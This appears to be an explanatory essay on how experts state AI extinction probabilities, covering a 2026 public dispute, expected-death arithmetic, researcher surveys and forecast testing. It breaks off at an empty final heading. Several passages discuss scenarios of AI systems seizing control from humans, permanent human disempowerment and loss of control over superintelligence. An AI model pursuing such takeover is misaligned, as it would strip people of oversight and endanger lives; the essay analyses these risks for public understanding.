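# Small probabilities of catastrophe: how experts state and interpret them, and whether a 5 percent chance of extinction equals a certain loss of 5 percent of people

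## What a 5 percent chance of extinction means, and the comparison with a certain loss

Scientists, forecasters and technology executives sometimes state the chance of human extinction as a percentage. The cause may be a pandemic, a nuclear war or, in most of the recent public argument, artificial intelligence (AI). Nobody has ever observed human extinction, so the percentages rest on judgement, and they vary enormously between experts. One way to judge the severity of a 5 percent chance is to multiply it by the number of people alive, about 8.3 billion. The result is 415 million, so on this reasoning a 5 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 415 million people.

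### The dispute of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, publicly backed him and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes the original posts and a follow-up in which Hubinger called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, arising once AI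 systems improve their own successors.

The BBC then asked Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, about Hubinger's figure. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, Hinton replied that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", that it would be very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1 percent, and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. But if nobody can estimate the risk, it is not obvious what rules out 1 percent. Hinton probably meant that people who know this little should not be confident of safety, which is a reason to reject very low figures but not much of a reason to choose 10 percent over 4 or 30. He came close to saying so in October, in an interview with the Guardian. According to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese report of the interview, he explained that he was not making a prediction and used the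 number to convey that the danger is real and serious. He added that nobody would get into a car with a 10 percent chance of overturning.

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Many people took Hubinger's reply for either a public-relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. Axios suggested that the shock arose because people inside an AI laboratory can use "10 percent" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft.

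The summary box in The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) also misattributed the estimate to Anthropic. Hubinger had written "I personally think", and the article itself attributes the estimate correctly. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* noted that Anthropic had assigned no such probability.

A week after the posts, the polling firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults about the risk for Politico. Of these, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 55 percent favoured slowing AI development and 13 percent opposed it, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. These results can't be attributed to Hubinger's number, since the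 respondents had also lived through a summer of news about AI systems hacking real companies. The Politico respondents also chose among words rather than percentages, so someone who ticked "moderate risk" may have had 1 percent or 30 percent in mind.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Some probabilities can be estimated from records of past cases. If a million people catch a disease each year and 50,000 of them die of it, the frequency of death is 5 percent. For human extinction, the nearest equivalent is the record of other species. A reader's comment under *ai might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies a chance of roughly one in 100,000 of dying out in any ten-year period. The commenter thinks humans are much hardier than most mammals and lowers the estimate to one in ten million. Hubinger's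 figure for the same length of time is a million times higher. Almost all of the gap comes from the choice of what to count. Mammals died out through competition and changes of climate, and none of them was building machines that might become smarter than it was, so the count is informative only if one already believes that AI does not change the odds much. The commenter wants strong evidence before giving up the low figure, such as an AI catastrophe that kills a million people, while Hubinger evidently thinks the existing evidence is enough.

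Hubinger's 10 percent is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person believes something will happen. Someone whose subjective probability is 5 percent expects the event about as strongly as they would expect to draw the only black ball from a bag of twenty. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) quotes Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, attacking such numbers on the ground that a figure does not become scientific because a scientist states it. Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who estimates these probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Huang puts the chance that AI destroys the world by 2030 at zero, which is as subjective as Hinton's figure and much more confident.

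In *how do we make uncertainty usable*, Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about extinction, responds to the more general complaint that institutions cannot act on subjective probabilities. She uses the stock market as an example. A particular company cannot go bankrupt often enough for anyone to measure its monthly rate of bankruptcy. Investors still guess at the chance from the details of the company's situation, their guesses move its share price, and the price changes other people's decisions. She adds that even medical statistics describe an average patient whom no actual patient quite resembles. One of her readers objected that traders stake money on their guesses, while most AI researchers who give such numbers do not. That is a fair objection to the quality of the numbers, and bankruptcies are also common enough for investors to learn from past mistakes. But the objection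 does not affect Grace's main point that people already let unverifiable guesses about single events guide very large decisions.

### Event, period, condition and prevention

A percentage for extinction is incomplete unless the person giving it specifies the event, the period, any condition it depends on, and the preventive action they assume. People who use the popular term p(doom), meaning their subjective probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, usually don't specify most of these.

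Hubinger was unusually clear that he meant the death of all humans. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", as quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios there was a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could describe many outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that such phrases don't distinguish. In extinction, no living human remains. In irreversible collapse, people may survive but can never restore a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses influence over its long-term future and has no realistic way to regain it, possibly while everyone lives in comfort. All three are existential catastrophes, but the last might involve no deaths. Multiplying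 a 5 percent p(doom) that includes disempowerment by 8.3 billion people therefore doesn't give the expected number of deaths.

The error can also go the other way, because the chance of extinction can understate the expected deaths. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that if AI systems seized control from humans, about half of all people would die in expectation, with only about a 25 percent chance that everyone would. If a takeover is 20 percent likely, the chance of extinction is 5 percent, which accounts for 415 million expected deaths. But the expected deaths from takeover total 10 percent of humanity, or 830 million, and half of them come from outcomes in which some people survive.

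The period matters just as much. To compare figures for different periods, one can convert each into the constant yearly chance that would produce it. If the chance over *n* years is *p*, the yearly chance *r* is

$$r = 1-(1-p)^{1/n}.$$

A 5 percent chance by 2100, some 74 years away, is equivalent to a constant chance of about 0.07 percent a year. A 10 percent chance in ten years is about 1 percent a year, fifteen times as much, and if that yearly chance persisted until 2100, the total would reach 54 percent. The constant rate is used only for comparison, and nobody actually forecasts it. Hubinger is worried about the arrival of superintelligence, so the risk he describes is presumably concentrated around that time.

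Small slips in wording can therefore distort an estimate substantially. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade" and Hubinger "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives Hubinger's period correctly in its text, but its summary says "this decade". Ten percent by the end of 2030 would mean about 2.4 percent a year, more than double the annual rate implied by Hubinger's wording.

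Part of the quarrel between Hinton and Huang also dissolves once the dates are in view. Huang's zero is for 2030, as NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* notes, and Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, in the DoNews account, is for the next few decades. One person could hold something close to both views without contradiction. (Huang and Hinton do still disagree, above all about whether to slow down.)

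Some forecasts are conditional. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. Turning this into an unconditional forecast requires an estimate of how likely people are to build superintelligence without that alignment. Similarly, someone who thinks that superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of arriving this century, and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone if it does, should put extinction by this route at 5 percent (0.5 × 0.1). Both "10 percent" and "5 percent" accurately describe that person's view, but a listener who confuses them can be wrong by a factor of two, and by far more when the condition is unlikely.

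Christiano's condition assumes that nobody has made alignment more robust. Most published figures come with no stated assumption about prevention. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* reports Michael Nielsen's complaint that people in the AI industry treat the probability of doom as fixed, whatever they themselves choose to do. The complaint is a good one, because the same person could give very different figures depending on whether they assume business as usual or allow for the likely response. The Los Angeles Times describes optimists who reason that people and governments have usually adjusted in time to avert predicted disasters, such as the Y2K computer bug. Such an optimist might agree with Hubinger about an unattended superintelligence and still give a much lower number. Hubinger's own figure seems to allow for current efforts, since he says that Anthropic is trying its best and is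 not clearly on track, but he did not say how much future regulation he had assumed.

### Expected loss and the equivalence

Suppose now that someone has settled all of this and arrives at a 5 percent chance that every living person dies. The expected loss of a prospect is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of each outcome's loss times its probability. In the simplest case there are two outcomes, everyone dying and nobody dying, and the expected number of deaths is

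$$0.05 \times 8.3\ \text{billion} + 0.95 \times 0 = 415\ \text{million}.$$

The certain death of 415 million people has the same expected loss as a 5 percent chance that all 8.3 billion die. The expected-loss equivalence adds a moral claim to this undisputed arithmetic. It holds that two prospects with the same expected number of deaths are equally bad, so the 5 percent chance of extinction is exactly as bad as the certain loss. The word "expected" can mislead, because nobody should expect 415 million deaths from the gamble, in which either zero or 8.3 billion people die.

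The two prospects can look alike to an individual. If a lottery picked the 415 million victims, each person would face a 5 percent chance of death, the same as under the threat of extinction. *ai might kill everyone* takes this personal view of the probability. It puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 1 or 2 percent, which is on the optimistic side for its author's circle, and tells readers that they are a lot more likely to die from AI than in a car accident.

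The claim that a 5 percent chance of extinction equals a certain loss of 5 percent of people seems to have no standard source, but people still use the reasoning behind it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers does so in a blog post of October 16, 2026, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* Gowers had agreed to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, founded by his fellow mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Explaining Tsimerman's view that AI safety needs all hands, Gowers writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the effort is surely worth it, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That figure (0.001 × 8.3 billion, or 8.3 million) is correct only if he means 0.1 of a percentage point, for instance a fall from 5 to 4.9 percent. Reducing a 5 percent risk by 0.1 percent *of* its value would save an expected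 415,000 lives.

Gowers's conclusion requires only that eight million expected lives matter enough to justify some mathematicians' time. It does not require the cut in risk to be exactly as good as rescuing eight million identifiable people, and he never says that it is. It also does not depend on an estimate of the total risk, about which he says he is very uncertain. His calculation does assume that cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth the same whether the risk falls from 5 percent to 4.9 percent or from 0.1 percent to zero, and that somebody could tell whether the mathematicians had achieved the cut.

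The full equivalence can fail in two separate places. The 5 percent may carry no information about the world, only about the person who states it, and multiplying the probability by the number of deaths may be the wrong way to measure how bad the risk is. A reliable 5 percent would not show that a gamble with everyone's life is morally the same as a certain massacre. And two people who fully accept the multiplication can still reach very different totals, since over the next ten years Hubinger's figure yields at least 830 million expected deaths and the mammal-based figure of one in ten million yields 830.

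## Expert surveys: what the published percentages measure

The best-known 5 percent figure probably comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in the autumn of 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent to the main question about extinction.

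### The AI Impacts surveys

Only 1,321 people saw that main question, because AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three wordings. All three concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" but differed in the cause and deadline.

| Cause and deadline in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
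| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future advances in AI, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of advanced AI is one of the ways in which advances in AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet researchers asked about loss of control gave higher answers than those asked the general question, in both 2022 and 2023. The gap between the 2023 means is about 2.7 standard errors, too large to put down to chance. No researcher saw both wordings, so none contradicted themselves. Naming a mechanism probably made the catastrophe easier to picture. The 100-year deadline made little difference, so either researchers expect any such disaster within a century or they paid the deadline little attention.

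Grace's team also asked nearly everyone to assume that machines will one day be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100 percent among the possible long-run effects on humanity. The median for "extremely bad" effects, with human extinction as the example, was again 5 percent, but the mean was only 9 percent. The lower mean is odd, because assuming that such machines will exist ought to raise the estimate if AI could cause extinction mainly by outperforming people at everything. Perhaps dividing 100 percent reminded people to leave room for good outcomes.

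The mean therefore ranged from 9 to 19.4 percent within a single questionnaire. The researchers' dates varied even more. Their combined forecast gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but did not give them the same chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2116, although an occupation is arguably a set of tasks. Grace and her colleagues take such gaps as evidence that even the aggregate answers are not an accurate guide.

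AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. The mean answer to the general extinction question was 18.3 percent and the median was 10 percent. Across all three wordings, 51 percent of the 1,489 people who answered put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more. The commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles as 1, 10 and 25 percent, and asks what a non-expert should make of a field that can't agree on anything.

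These answers were almost two years old when the public argument over Hubinger's 10 percent began. The sample also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew it. Opinion may well have changed since. In December 2024, 34 percent said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and the same share said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The questions and samples differ, so the comparison is only weak evidence of a change.

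### Why the answers are 1, 5 and 10

Between 2023 and 2024 the median answer to the general question doubled, from 5 to 10 percent, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points, most likely because people answer in round numbers. Hardly anyone can distinguish a 6 percent risk of extinction from a 7 percent risk, so answers cluster at values such as 1, 5 and 10. Many respondents probably use these numbers almost as words, with 1 meaning a remote chance that they won't rule out and 5 meaning a small chance that deserves attention.

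When answers cluster like this, the median can stay the same while opinion shifts, and then jump. In 2023, the share of researchers who answered 10 percent or more was between 41.2 and 51.4 percent, depending on the wording. In 2024, it was 51 percent across the three wordings. Once more than half of researchers answer 10 percent or more, the median moves from 5 percent, usually to 10, even if only a few in every hundred have changed their minds. It would therefore be misleading to describe the change as researchers doubling their estimate of the risk.

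Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey's methods, that respondents who say 5 percent probably don't mean something far smaller that they rounded to a whole number. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001 percent, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally choose 0 or 1. Many other respondents gave 10 percent or more, and it would be strange if those answers were also failed attempts to write a tiny number. She does suspect that many of the zeros and ones stand for tiny fractions of a percent. Her argument about rounding seems right, but college graduates in another study gave much lower figures when researchers asked for odds and supplied examples of rare events.

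### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told Scientific American that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. Some required respondents to assume that machines will outperform humans at everything, and in his view almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents analyzed the risks carefully, and noted that nobody asked them to justify their predictions.

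The assumption he criticised appears in the question in which people divided up 100 percent, but not in the three extinction wordings. Those wordings produced higher means, so the assumption can't have inflated the headline figures. His broader complaint about the survey's perspective is harder to dismiss, because someone who has to give a probability of extinction has to treat it as a real possibility, at least for a moment. According to Portfolio, when a different study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. The contrast suggests that the percentages exist partly because researchers were asked for them, although a person can consistently give extinction a 5 percent chance and worry more about disinformation.

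Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, or what the imagined AI could do and when. More detail would make the answers easier to interpret but not necessarily lower, since answers were highest for the wording that named a cause, the loss of human control.

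In her published replies, Grace makes fairly modest claims for the numbers. She told Scientific American that at least one survey ought to find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. In the FAQ she adds that the survey disproves the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. She also thinks that, since policy has to rest on guesses anyway, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. But she calls the forecasts rough estimates and thinks they should usually prompt more dedicated analysis of the risks, rather than action on the exact numbers. Dietterich also wants that kind of analysis and thinks society should fund it. The two disagree mainly about whether the survey helps to bring about such analysis or just produces headlines in its place.

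Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the stated probability refers to literal extinction and how much to disempowerment. The difference matters a great deal for any count of deaths. She sees some evidence that the share for literal extinction is low, and some respondents wrote in that they had other outcomes in mind. News outlets nevertheless ran headlines in January 2024 announcing a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

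Critics have also pointed to the survey's funding, some of which comes from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to existential risk from AI. Grace replies that she has little reason to please funders because money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents to raise the response rate. She says it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

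### The people who did not answer

About 85 percent of the researchers contacted in 2023 never replied. Of those who did, 40 percent gave extinction or something similar at least a 10 percent chance. Paul Christiano, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest, the share across the whole field would be only about 20 percent.

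AI Impacts had tried to keep worried people from being overrepresented. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and about 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey out of fear of extinction, and their median answer was also 5 percent, which makes it very hard to argue that worried enthusiasts produced that figure.

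It is less informative about sceptics who declined to take part on principle, as Dietterich did. In 2024 the team asked non-respondents why they had not taken part. Twelve replied, and two of them said they partly wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Based on this tiny sample and a few anecdotes, AI Impacts suggests that such objections could account for about 10 percent of non-respondents, but considers even that unlikely.

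Even if 10 percent of non-respondents in 2023 were principled sceptics who would all have answered below 5 percent, the median on the question about extremely bad outcomes would still be 5 percent, provided the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied. Those sceptics would make up about 8.5 percent of everyone invited, and including them would lower the share answering 5 percent or more from 57.8 to about 53 percent. But the same adjustment would push the 2024 median below 10 percent, because it would cut the share answering 10 percent or more from 51 to about 46 percent.

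Selection may also work in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about their field. Researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were less likely than others to respond in 2023, and those who did respond gave higher median risks. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't answer strangers who email her extra work. She guessed that the survey would attract junior people and objected that it left out the conferences devoted to AI and ethics. It is unclear whether having more junior respondents or leaving out those conferences would raise or lower the estimate.

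### Other groups and other catastrophes

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and superforecasters, people with accurate records in forecasting tournaments, spent months trying to change each other's minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. These medians correspond to roughly 250 million and 32 million expected deaths. The tournament counted a disaster as extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survived, so the figures do not include outcomes in which humanity loses control to AI but survives in larger numbers. The tournament ended before ChatGPT was released. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90 percent of participants gave answers ranging from about one in a million to 37 percent.

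The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in waves. In the ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, it asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI progresses up to 2030. Assuming that progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. Assuming that progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median estimates were 1, 5 and 10 percent.

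The 2 and 10 percent figures are chances of catastrophe, not extinction, and each applies only under its own scenario. Someone who gave the two scenarios equal chances and ignored everything in between would arrive at 6 percent by 2100. The 10 percent figure also leaves the number of deaths unclear. At today's population, expected deaths would be about 83 million if every such catastrophe killed just over a tenth of humanity, and 830 million if every one killed everybody. The 2022 tournament offers a rough way to narrow this range. Its AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 12 percent and the chance of extinction at 3 percent. At that ratio, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would include a 2.5 percent chance of extinction, but nobody knows whether the ratio still holds.

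Lower thresholds for harm produce much higher percentages. The median expert on the same panel gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over several rounds in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Those outcomes included a million deaths (about one in 8,300 people alive) or $100 billion in losses, so the percentages are not necessarily more alarming than Hubinger's forecast.

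Who is asked can matter even more than the definition. In February 2026, organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who let the organisers share their answers, estimates ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with a median of 25 and a mean of 34. A high median is unsurprising because these people work on existential risk because they take it seriously. They also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put extinction itself below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, while another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

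Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put a version of AI Impacts' question to people attending a talk at Harvard on Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median answer among 89 of them was in the range of 40 to 60 percent before the event and 60 to 80 percent after it. Kestin and Soares attribute the gap between these answers and the researchers' 5 percent partly to self-selection, since people chose to come to an event with that title. Their question also added an assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and it offered seven ranges instead of a blank space. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates after an hour of argument and none lowered them, so those estimates were presumably not very firmly held.

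Individual researchers' estimates also vary widely. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss in a series of interviews described by Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade Research, which made the series, acknowledges that it recruited interviewees through its own contacts and that they are not representative. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80 percent, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others considered the risk low, and a third group said that too little is known for anyone to make an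 estimate. Any median or mean leaves out this third group, although their view is also an expert opinion.

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, give much more similar estimates of existential risk from AI than human researchers do. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' general question to 241 models. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the researchers surveyed in 2023. The models learned from human writing, which probably included the published surveys, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Treating their answers as further evidence would therefore largely mean counting the same human opinions twice.

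### One number from many answers

To estimate expected deaths from a survey, one has to reduce hundreds of answers to a single probability and multiply it by 8.3 billion people. For the general question in 2023, the median gives 415 million expected deaths and the mean gives about 1.3 billion. With the 2024 answers, the totals are 830 million and 1.5 billion. All four calculations count disempowerment as the death of everyone, so they probably overstate the deaths that respondents had in mind.

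The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size. It describes a typical researcher's view, but it doesn't reflect how far the extreme answers are from the middle. A respondent above the median could change their answer from 30 percent to 90 percent without changing the median. Ignoring that distance is sensible if the extreme answers are mostly mistakes, but it loses information if some of those respondents understand something the others have missed.

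The mean gives every answer equal weight. It is the right probability for someone who thinks one respondent has the correct figure but has no idea which. It also fits the calculation of expected loss, because if each researcher multiplied their own probability by 8.3 billion people, the average of their totals would be 8.3 billion times the mean.

Some forecasters prefer to average the odds. They convert each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the odds of all *n* respondents together, take the *n*th root and convert the result back into a probability:

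$$o=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n},\qquad p=\frac{o}{1+o}.$$

This method assumes that people err by a factor, so that among small probabilities the step from 0.1 to 1 percent counts about as much as the step from 1 to 10. It gives great influence to very low answers, which hardly affect the mean. Three imaginary respondents are enough to show the difference:

| Answers | Median | Mean | Averaged odds |
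|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 25% | 10% | 12% | 6.7% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 25% | 10% | 11.7% | 1.5% |
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 10% | 33.7% | 17.8% |

Averaging the odds also fails if anybody answers zero, because a single zero makes the product zero. In 2023, at least one in twenty researchers answered zero. An analyst would have to replace those zeros with some small number, and choosing 0.0001 percent instead of 0.1 percent would lower the combined odds by almost 30 percent. If Grace is right that many zeros and ones stand for tiny fractions, the surveys don't record how small those fractions are, which is the information this method depends on most.

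A minority of respondents heavily influences the mean, which seems the most natural average to use for expected deaths. The quartiles in the 2024 survey were 1, 10 and 25 percent, so the lower three quarters of respondents can contribute at most 9 percentage points to the mean of about 18. The highest quarter's answers must therefore average at least 37 percent and account for at least half of the 1.5 billion expected deaths. Whether these respondents deserve that much influence depends on whether they forecast better or worse than their colleagues, and AI Impacts did not select anyone for forecasting skill.

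## Track records: whether such percentages can be tested

If someone could check the forecasts of the most worried quarter of researchers, it would be easier to decide whether they deserve so much influence on the mean. A weather forecaster who gives a 5 percent chance of rain on each of a hundred days should see rain on about five of them. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast. If it doesn't, the outcome is still consistent with a 5 percent forecast, which gave survival a 95 percent chance.

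Survival is therefore very weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 is 5 percent or 0.38 percent, the median superforecaster's figure in the 2022 tournament. If humanity is still alive in 2100, that person should move from 50:50 to about 51:49 in favour of the lower figure.

Rare events take many trials to test even when they can repeat. If something has a 5 percent chance of happening in each independent trial, the chance that it never happens in *n* trials is 0.95 to the power *n*. By the usual 95 percent standard, a statistician rejects the 5 percent rate once that chance falls below 0.05:

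$$0.95^{58}\approx 0.051,\qquad 0.95^{59}\approx 0.048.$$

It therefore takes 59 trials without the event to reject a rate of 5 percent. Rejecting 1 percent takes 299 and rejecting one in a million takes about three million, but nobody has run any trials with an AI capable of killing everyone.

### The reliability objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on these numbers. In their view, a forecaster can persuade a sceptic with past observations of similar cases, a trustworthy model, or a record of accurate forecasts, and none of these is available for extinction caused by AI. They republished the essay in 2026 because they considered the newer estimates no more rigorous.

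Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. For asteroids, scientists can also use a model. They can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate from small AI failures how likely we are to lose control of a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a single correct reference class and that cases differ only in degree, but they think extinction from AI is far beyond the point where reference classes are useful.

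Forecasters rely on judgement when they have neither observations nor a model. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 12 percent or more. Their written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent machines.

A sceptic might still defer to people with good forecasting records on other subjects, which tournaments measure with scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, so it heavily penalises anyone who called an event nearly impossible before it happened. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are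 spread evenly from 0 to 1. One always states the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. To be 95 percent sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating tiny risks.

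These numbers are enormous because the thought experiment, oddly, has the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions hides the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and a similar calculation gives roughly 100,000 questions under either score. Only about a thousand of those would concern events with a true chance below 1 percent, and a judge could ask only that kind. A patient tournament organiser could therefore catch people who exaggerate the chances of ordinary rare events. But skill with ordinary events may not carry over to other kinds. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. A good record on elections would not persuade anyone to believe that forecast.

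They also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict what others may do.

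That is a political principle, and it doesn't make the low estimates any more reliable. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers points out that the uncertainty applies to low estimates as well as high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, which is itself a forecast with no reference class or track record. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader reasonably asks whether governments shouldn't also check that their policies do some good if the risk is high. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, goes further and calls such predictions meaningless. But rejecting a 5 percent estimate as a hunch doesn't show that the chance is close to zero.

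Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, makes a more modest case for stating numbers. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he acknowledges that the experts and the superforecasters might both be wrong. He wants their figures on record so that other people can say whether they are more or less worried, and what they think the forecasters missed.

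### Markets and medicine

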